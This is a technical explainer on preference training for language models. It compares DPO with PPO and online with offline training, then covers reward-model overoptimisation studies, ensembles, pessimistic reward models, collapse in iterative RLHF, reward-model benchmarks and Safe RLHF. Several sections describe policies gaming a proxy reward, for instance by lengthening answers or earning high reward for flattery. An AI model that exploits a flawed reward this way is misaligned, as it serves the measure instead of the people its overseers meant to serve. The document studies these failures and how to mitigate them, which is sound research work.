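DPO starts from the formula for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, π_opt = π_ref · exp(r / β) / Z. Solving it for the reward gives

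r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and one can train the policy so that this implied reward agrees with people's choices. Put the policy in training in place of π_opt, and call the first term the implicit reward:

h(x, y) = β · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two completions to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with h in place of r:

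loss = −log σ( h(x, preferred) − h(x, rejected) )

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose people choose the preferred completion 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 between the two rewards. At β = 0.1, the policy matches that figure only when its odds of writing the preferred completion over the rejected one are e^10, or about 22,000, times the reference model's.

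A gradient step on the DPO loss follows ∇log π_θ(preferred) − ∇log π_θ(rejected), the same direction as RLOO with two completions. RLOO multiplies this direction by half the gap in reward. DPO multiplies it by β times the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the rejected completion being preferred, so pairs the policy already ranks confidently and correctly have little effect. The larger difference is that RLOO's two completions come from the current policy, while DPO's come from a fixed dataset.

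Unlike PPO, DPO needs no trained reward model, no value network, and no slow text generation during training. RLOO and GRPO also do without a value network, so DPO's advantage over them is smaller.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) proves that DPO, which skips the separate reward model, reaches the same policy as two-stage RLHF if comparisons are unlimited, the policy model can represent the optimal policy, and the reward model can represent the true reward.

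With limited data, very different policies can minimise DPO's loss. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example with three possible completions. The reference model produces each of the first two half the time and never produces the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a person preferred the first to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the second has probability zero, however the rest is split between the other two. A policy that produces the first 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss. Under the RLHF objective, any probability on the third completion would incur an infinite KL penalty.

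The example is extreme, because a real language model gives every text some probability. But the loss still depends only on texts in the dataset, so it doesn't directly control the probabilities of other texts. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the data. PPO would have sampled that response and applied the KL penalty to it.

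Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem by Song and colleagues that generalises this point. To guarantee convergence to the best policy, offline methods such as DPO need data that cover whatever any policy might generate, while methods that sample from the current policy need data that cover only what the best policy would generate.

### The comparisons of 2024

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new completions, a reward model selects a better and a worse one, and DPO trains on those pairs before the next round. PPO's lead over this version was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

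The difference was much larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers merged the labels into one preference that put safety first. Starting from a model fine-tuned on other data, PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8%, and removing pairs whose answers had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, though the answers were still clearly less helpful than PPO's. So a large part of DPO's failure came from a mismatch between the starting model and the dataset.

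A 34B model solved 15.2% of programming contest problems after supervised training, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. The reward came from test cases, however, so this is weak evidence about how well either method learns from human preferences.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used more varied data and tests. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and gave both algorithms the same labelled pairs, at most 60,908 from each dataset. PPO used those pairs to train its reward model. The table gives average scores over six benchmark categories. The starting model scored 56.8.

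| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, volunteers' choices | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, synthetic | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

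PPO and DPO differ in both the loss and the source of the training text, so neither study can separate the two effects. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss for offline and online training. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a set target. The offline version trained on the recorded pairs, and the online version trained on fresh samples from the current policy, ranked by a preference model trained on those same pairs.

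The online version reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the supervised model, so its advantage did not come only from moving further from that model. The gap was widest for summaries and helpfulness, and larger policies did not remove it.

### Online DPO against GRPO

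Tang and colleagues' result suggests that DPO is held back by old data and might match a policy gradient if given fresh data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They varied how often the model that generated the training completions was updated to the latest policy. Online DPO updated it at every step, "semi-online" DPO every 5 or 10 steps, and offline DPO never. In every version, the same 8B reward model scored the completions, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Their version of GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

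They trained on 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and tested on two chat benchmarks, each with two judge models. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for response length.

| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
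| DPO, new writer every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new writer every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO is far behind in every column. Online DPO does better than GRPO in three columns and worse in the fourth, so these results give no reason to prefer the policy gradient. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, offline DPO scored 53.7% on the Math500 test, while GRPO and the versions of DPO trained on fresher responses all scored between 57% and 59%. Updating the model that wrote the responses every 100 steps was enough to reach this range.

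The offline version used the same reward model, so the reward model alone can't explain why it did worse. The obvious remaining cause is the age of the text. The policies may also have moved different distances from the starting model, since the researchers chose each checkpoint by its reward rather than at a fixed KL divergence.

### The argument of "All Roads Lead to Likelihood"

It is surprising that fresh samples help, because a reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and optimisation is exact, then training a reward model and maximising its reward leads to the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly.

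They then tested the theory by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They compared offline and online DPO, using identical settings and the same number of gradient steps. Offline DPO trained on human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons picked the best and worst to train on. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both methods had less data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

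Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their maze example, checking a path only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right direction at every cell. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the policy has to learn from the comparisons how promising each partial text is. A reward model scores the finished text and can learn a simpler rule from the same data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for such simple rules, a much smaller set than all policies.

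Two findings fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out human choices better than policies trained as implicit reward models, although both started from the same checkpoint. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take much capacity.

The account also predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

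- They asked for summaries of two words, so that there was little left to plan. Online DPO then improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about 1 point.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE. Judging now requires knowing the human-written reference, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement.

Both results matched the predictions, but other explanations could also account for them. When summaries are only two words long, a modest set covers most of what a policy might plausibly write, so offline data should be enough whatever causes the usual gap. A reward model also can't predict the exact wording of a reference it has never seen, so its rankings of new summaries would be a poor guide to their ROUGE-L scores.

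### Separating the explanations

Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh samples have inherent value, because one could in principle compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. In practice, that would require summing over every possible text. Samples show where the policy currently puts its probability, including on texts missing from the dataset, so the reward model can correct it there. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether redundant samples make optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts brought almost no improvement. However, this tested the effect of more samples, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues found a benefit from newer ones. Tang and colleagues' tests of the offline data also suggest that newer samples help. Neither greater diversity nor better responses convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training, but offline training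 improved when the responses came from something close to the starting policy.

The reward model seems to matter as well. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) measured how much of its benefit remains without fresh samples. They trained a reward model on the recorded pairs, then trained the policy on the same pairs with the reward model's probabilities as part of the target. For example, a pair might count as a 70% preference, where ordinary DPO would treat it as certain. With a 2.8B Pythia model, and a larger model's scores in place of human judgement, the average win rate was 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for the new method and 72.7% for three rounds of iterative DPO. Zhang, Zhou and Cai call their method "comparable" to iterative DPO, but it closed only half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, and closing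 the rest probably requires new text.

A separate reward model may help by resisting noise. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, a policy trained as an implicit reward model could memorise the flipped labels completely, while a separate reward model of the same size could not. Shi and colleagues found that reward models also lost less accuracy when the number of comparisons was cut from 9,000 to 1,000. They prove a similar advantage for a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k · log d / n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d / n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, that is 345 / n against 1,000 / n, ignoring constants. But the faster rate requires a method that directly limits the number of features, and the guarantee for the computationally efficient alternative is weaker.

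A poor reward model makes RLHF perform worse than DPO. Shi and colleagues showed this by freezing parts of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. RLHF beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect, but online DPO won when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model could train only its last layers. They suspect that a poor reward model also affected the results in the original DPO paper, where DPO beat a PPO baseline whose reward model started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs.

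PPO can also use prompts without labels, which offline DPO cannot. Ivison and colleagues found that this helped only when the prompts closely matched the test. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, rose from 46% to 62% with a 70B reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set. Adding maths and coding prompts to a general mix lowered the overall average from 62.8 to 62.4.

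Tuning explains much of the variation in PPO's results. In Xu and colleagues' coding experiments, normalising advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised PPO's success rate on introductory problems from 18.0% to 44.4%. The supervised model had scored 38.6%, so PPO without these changes had made it much worse. The same changes hardly mattered on dialogue, where PPO's replies scored 0.706 on a separate reward model before tuning and 0.718 after, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO.

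Uneven tuning is a less likely cause of the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version but only one for the online version, and Swamy and colleagues say they spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO. However, when Spangher and colleagues gave DPO and PPO equal tuning budgets, DPO beat PPO.

### The case for DPO

The best argument for DPO is that it is fast. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments it took 0.92 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO. It also has fewer settings to get wrong, and it can learn from pairs of responses that other models wrote, as it did for Olmo 3.

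PPO can still fail badly when experienced researchers run it. When Ivison and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama 3 8B, DPO raised the average score from 61.3 to 64.1, and PPO with a 70B reward model raised it to 65.8. With a different mix of prompts, the same PPO setup scored 58.9, below the starting model. A developer who can train only once might reasonably choose DPO and give up a point or two to avoid that risk.

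Offline DPO also depends less on the quality of a reward model. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, leaving them barely better than random, DPO's average win rate fell to 37.6%. Iterative DPO's fell to 11.3%, because each round trained on the reward model's mistakes. But with 30% flipped, iterative DPO was still ahead, by 54.4% to 49.1%.

DPO can also be trained online, which is the usual defence against the evidence for online training. Online DPO works, but it gives up most of the savings because it needs a reward model and constant generation, just as GRPO does. Semi-online DPO is a better compromise. If the model generating the text is updated only every 10 or 100 steps, many machines can generate in parallel without waiting for each training update. Lanchantin and colleagues lost little or nothing on most tests with this approach.

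### Matched comparisons

Given the same human labels, training on fresh samples scored by a reward model usually beats offline DPO. The reported size of the advantage depends heavily on the test. Ivison and colleagues' 0.7-point advantage is an average across tests that include factual knowledge, which preference training hardly changed with either algorithm. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, their PPO models led by 3.4 points. Swamy and colleagues measured their advantage of 10 to 12 points only on summarisation, the task both policies were trained on.

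When DPO and a policy-gradient method use the same reward model and train on samples from the current policy, neither consistently outperforms the other. The evidence comes mainly from Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with one 8B model. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat iterative DPO on dialogue, but PPO also trained on samples from a more recent version of the policy, because iterative DPO generates a large batch of text and trains on all of it before generating more.

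None of these studies matched total compute. Swamy and colleagues came closest by matching gradient steps, and found that a second pass of offline DPO over the human comparisons improved the policy less than a round of online DPO. But they did not count the compute used to generate and score 25 summaries per post. A developer could instead spend the money for that compute on better comparisons, and the 9.5-point spread across Ivison and colleagues' datasets suggests that this might sometimes help more.

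## How far a reward model can be trusted: experiments with a gold reward

Methods that train on fresh samples usually use a reward model to score them, so overoptimisation limits how far they can usefully optimise a policy. Stiennon and colleagues showed this with human labellers. They trained PPO policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

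As the policy moved away from its starting point, labellers liked its summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model predicted that their preference would keep rising. One of the policies tested reached a divergence of 250 nats, compared with 14 for the 6.7B policy in the main results. This experiment measured overoptimisation directly, but each policy needed a new round of labelling, so repeating it for many sizes of reward model and dataset would have cost too much.

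### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the labellers. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They took InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the "gold" standard. By definition, whichever answer it scored higher was better.
2. A supervised policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers kept a tenth of these for testing.
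3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against a proxy, then scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

The experiments optimised with either PPO, usually with no KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score without changing the policy's parameters.

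The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrates the problem with best-of-n. A 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge" among 10 answers, and to a sentence about a tornado among 100. The proxy score of the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and these are treated as correct in the experiment.

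### The two curves and where they peak

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues wrote them in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − c · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − c · log d)

R is the average gold score, and a and c are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. The researchers chose their best-of-n curve using results with up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning curve because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried. That curve can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

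The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve is where its slope is zero. Differentiating d · (a − c · log d) gives

R′(d) = a − c · log d − c

which is zero when log d = a/c − 1. The peak is therefore at

d_peak = e^(a/c − 1), with a gold score of c · d_peak

The score returns to zero when log d = a/c, where d is e times its value at the peak. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times what it was at the peak.

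Suppose a = 0.5 and c = 0.2. Then a/c = 2.5 and the peak is at d = e^1.5 = 4.48.

| d | KL divergence in nats | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.67 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −0.62 |

In this example, the policy gets four fifths of the possible improvement in the first 4 nats of divergence, so stopping early loses little. Training until the divergence is three times its best value loses a quarter of the improvement. Beyond 148 nats, the policy is worse than before training, even though its proxy score may still be rising.

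The peak is very sensitive to c. Lowering c from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the best score from 0.90 to 1.55.

### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues relate the two constants to different kinds of error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy will then score, on average, 1 point above the mean on the gold model. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Errors like this lower a, but they can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

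The fall seems to come mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments, and they attribute most of c to such failures.

### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

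Larger proxies were more robust. With PPO, the same value of *a* fitted proxies of every size, while *c* fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. With a larger reward model, the gold reward therefore reaches a higher peak, and reaches it further from the initial policy.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score after optimisation, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

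Increasing the policy's size did not make it exploit the proxy more. A 6B policy started with better answers than a 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

Surprisingly, the KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but not its gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have done. This is still useful to a developer who doesn't know where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

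PPO also reached the same gold score as best-of-n only at a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy, though PPO's best gold score was higher. A policy's probabilities can change a great deal without affecting either the gold score or the reward model's score, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods have optimised. This weakens comparisons of algorithms at equal divergence, including those between online and offline training.

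### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, whereas human labellers often disagree. The gold and proxy models were also both versions of GPT-3, so they may make some of the same errors. If the policy exploits a shared error, both scores will rise, and the experiment will overstate how far the proxy can be trusted.

The design also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. If people choose an answer because it looks correct when it isn't, a perfect model of their choices would still reward it. Gao and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their work. Their curves therefore show how well one model imitates another, which is only part of how well a reward model represents people.

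### Ensembles

Using several reward models might protect against a policy that exploits the mistakes of one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same data, differing only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

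Suppose the five models score one answer at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all score another at 1.3.

| Reward | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.08 | 1.30 |

The mean favours the first answer because of one high score, which is probably an error. The other two rewards favour the second.

The researchers used a 1.4B Pythia policy and a 7B gold model trained on human preferences. To imitate disagreement between labellers, they repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped. With 44M proxies and best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy, and by about 75% with the flipped labels. The lowest-score and variance methods showed no overoptimisation with up to 12,500 samples, but the mean method did overoptimise on the flipped labels.

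Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rewards reduced it, but preventing it also took a KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably lower quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. Four or five reward models were enough, and the benefit remained when the proxies were nearly as large as the policy. The reward models all start from the same pretrained model, so training them takes fairly little compute, but all of them must score every answer.

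### Staying close to the reward model's data

Ensembles work only when their members disagree. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all overrate the same unfamiliar answer, and then even the lowest score is too high. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried to detect unfamiliar text directly.

Their reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token, alongside the one that outputs a score. It learns both to score and to predict the answers in its preference data. A token counts as unsupported if it has zero probability in that data, given the preceding text. A trained language model gives every token some probability, so applying this definition requires a probability cut-off.

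To test the idea, the researchers paired answers written during training with answers from the starting policy. When the answers contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs, about the same as on its test set. When they contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance. Such answers also became more common as training went on.

The algorithm is PPO with different training targets for the value network. After an unsupported token, the target becomes the lowest possible value, so training discourages that token. Supported tokens keep their usual targets. The KL penalty, by contrast, discourages any move away from the reference model, even towards text that the reward model can judge well.

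The experiments used a 7B policy and proxy reward models of 774M, 1.1B and 2.7B parameters. With the new method, the gold score kept rising at all three proxy sizes. Most of the alternatives overoptimised, including ordinary PPO and ensembles of four models. Constrained PPO, which stops each reward at a threshold, held the proxy score steady while the gold score continued to change. The evaluation again used a model as the gold standard, and the method assumes that the reward model is reliable on familiar text. If labellers consistently chose flattering answers, the method would treat the resulting high reward for flattery as reliable.

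### Pessimistic reward models

Another approach is to correct the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, let best-of-n sampling search for overrated answers, then lowered their scores. Their method fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to minimise

(average score of the best-of-n answers − average score of the reference policy's answers) + w · (prediction loss on the human comparisons)

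At each step, training takes the answer that the current reward model scores highest out of 64 for each prompt, and lowers its score relative to the scores of the reference policy's answers. The second part, with weight w, keeps the reward model consistent with the human choices. An answer should therefore keep a high score only if the human choices support it.

The researchers trained 1B Pythia policies to summarise Reddit posts and asked a 32B judge model to compare the results with human-written summaries.

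| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model and improved the one trained on the pessimistic reward model. A policy can evidently move more than 100 nats from its starting point and still write decent summaries, so the damage comes from exploiting the reward model's errors rather than from the distance itself.

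On this task, however, the best pessimistic policy beat ordinary PPO with a KL penalty by only 0.6 points, and the extra fine-tuning stage takes more work than setting a penalty. The method did better at writing positive film reviews, where a model supplied both the preference labels and the final score. It scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

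The remedies above all work with a fixed set of labels. A developer can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the constants stay the same, the gold score is

R = k · (d/k) · (a − c · log(d/k)) = d · (a − c · log d + c · log k)

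With a = 0.5 and c = 0.2, going to d = 8 in one round gives 0.67. Two rounds of d = 4 give 0.89 each, or 1.78 in total. This estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last and that distances from different rounds add. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

The reward model may get worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting text reinforces the error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists blind spots shared by policies and the models that judge them as a main cause of such failures.

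Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to a term missing from the gradient. The policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so changing the policy changes future rewards as well as current ones. The full gradient is the ordinary policy gradient plus a term for this effect on the reward model. PPO and REINFORCE omit that term because they treat the reward model as fixed.

Computing the term exactly is too expensive for a large model. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, an approximate version adds this correction to the reward of each answer:

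correction = −γ · (r − u) · g

Here r is the answer's current score, u is its true value, and g measures how far one training step on the answer would move its score. Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 3.0 when its true value is 1.0, with g = 2 and γ = 0.1. The correction is −0.4, which lowers the reward to 2.6. An answer correctly scored at 2.8 keeps its reward, which is now the higher of the two. The exact term also favours text that would push the reward model towards higher scores in general, which seems unsafe. The approximation avoids this by counting only an answer's effect on its own score.

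True values are unknown outside a simulation, so the researchers also tried a version that estimates the error by comparing successive reward models. If an answer's score fell after the last retraining, the previous model had probably overrated it.

In a simulation with a known true reward, ordinary retraining first moved towards the best solution and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. The reward model in this simulation was small and learned from only the 50 most recent examples. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one made ordinary retraining work much better. Stiennon and colleagues retrained on every comparison they had collected, which probably makes such a loop less likely.

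The language-model experiment was also small. A 1B Llama policy wrote eight answers to each prompt and trained on the best one, and another 1B model supplied the preference labels. After 500 rounds, a 9B judge model compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Ignoring ties, the corrected policy beat the ordinary one 63.2% of the time when the correction used the labelling model's own preferences. This comparison is uneven because that version had extra information whenever it chose an answer. The version that needs no such information won 54.6% of the time, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The theory helps explain how retraining could fail, but there is little evidence yet that the correction is worth using on large models.

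### Accuracy on benchmarks

Developers often start from a published reward model, and the choice can matter a great deal, as it did in the HelpSteer3 experiments. They usually choose a model by its accuracy on a benchmark of answers already marked as better or worse.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. About 70% are real user requests that had not appeared in other tests. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Five sets of prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth set, called Ties, has prompts with several correct answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any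 wrong answer.

The best reward model tested on the new version of RewardBench, a Skywork model with 8B parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Models that led the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new version.

Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling, which uses a reward model much as the benchmark does. They predicted results after PPO less well. Training could go badly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model scored well. The earlier paper *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after training.

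### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, while the policy gradient also depends on the size of the difference. In the earlier example of a policy that writes A or B with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 0 gave a gradient of 0.25. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 rank the two answers in the same order, so accuracy is still 100%, but the gradient is 0.005, fifty times smaller.

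Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem about reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the policy actually writes. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model must still score some good answer far above the policy's usual ones, so this result doesn't support using inaccurate rewards in general.

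Multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, so the researchers normalise scores before comparing reward models. After that, the variance depends on how widely a reward model separates the answers the policy tends to write. Suppose a reward model scores a good answer at 1, a mediocre answer at 0.9 and gibberish at −1. If a policy writes gibberish half the time and splits the rest equally between good and mediocre answers, the reward variance is 0.95. If a better policy writes only good and mediocre answers, in equal numbers, the variance is 0.0025. The reward model ranks the answers perfectly in both cases, but it gives the weaker policy a strong signal to avoid gibberish and the better policy little signal to improve further.

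This may be one reason why the best reward model depends on the policy. A benchmark measures accuracy on answers from many models, but during training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers. Before a long training run, a developer could sample answers from the policy and check how much the reward model's scores vary and how well they agree with human preferences.

Razin and colleagues report that experiments with RLOO and GRPO, on models of up to 8B parameters, supported the theory. In some runs, training on a proxy with higher variance produced a better policy than training on the true reward. Coste and colleagues similarly found that PPO learned more slowly from their 1.3B reward models than from smaller ones, so they doubled the number of training steps. Larger reward models are more resistant to overoptimisation, but part of that apparent resistance could come from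 slower learning when every run has the same number of steps.

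## Safe RLHF: maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

Even a very accurate reward model combines everything labellers care about into one number. Suppose someone asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal consequences, while another gives a complete, well-organised plan. A labeller choosing between them must decide how much harm to accept in return for following the request, and labellers will decide this differently.

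*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue for scoring helpfulness and harm separately. The method trains the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit.

### Separate labels

Labellers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe if it posed no risk in any of them and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the example above, the plan ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

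This separation is somewhat artificial, and early consultations suggested that labellers would find it confusing, so the researchers wrote two guides with worked examples. The 70 labellers they kept, from about 200 candidates, had all matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time.

To see whether judging helpfulness and safety separately helped, the researchers also collected a single overall preference for the answers from the first round of training. Labellers agreed with one another on 61.7% of these overall preferences, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. In quality checks, they agreed with the researchers less than 80% of the time, down from at least 90% with separate judgements.

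### The cost model

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the usual pairwise loss. The cost model has the same design, but gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(less harmful))

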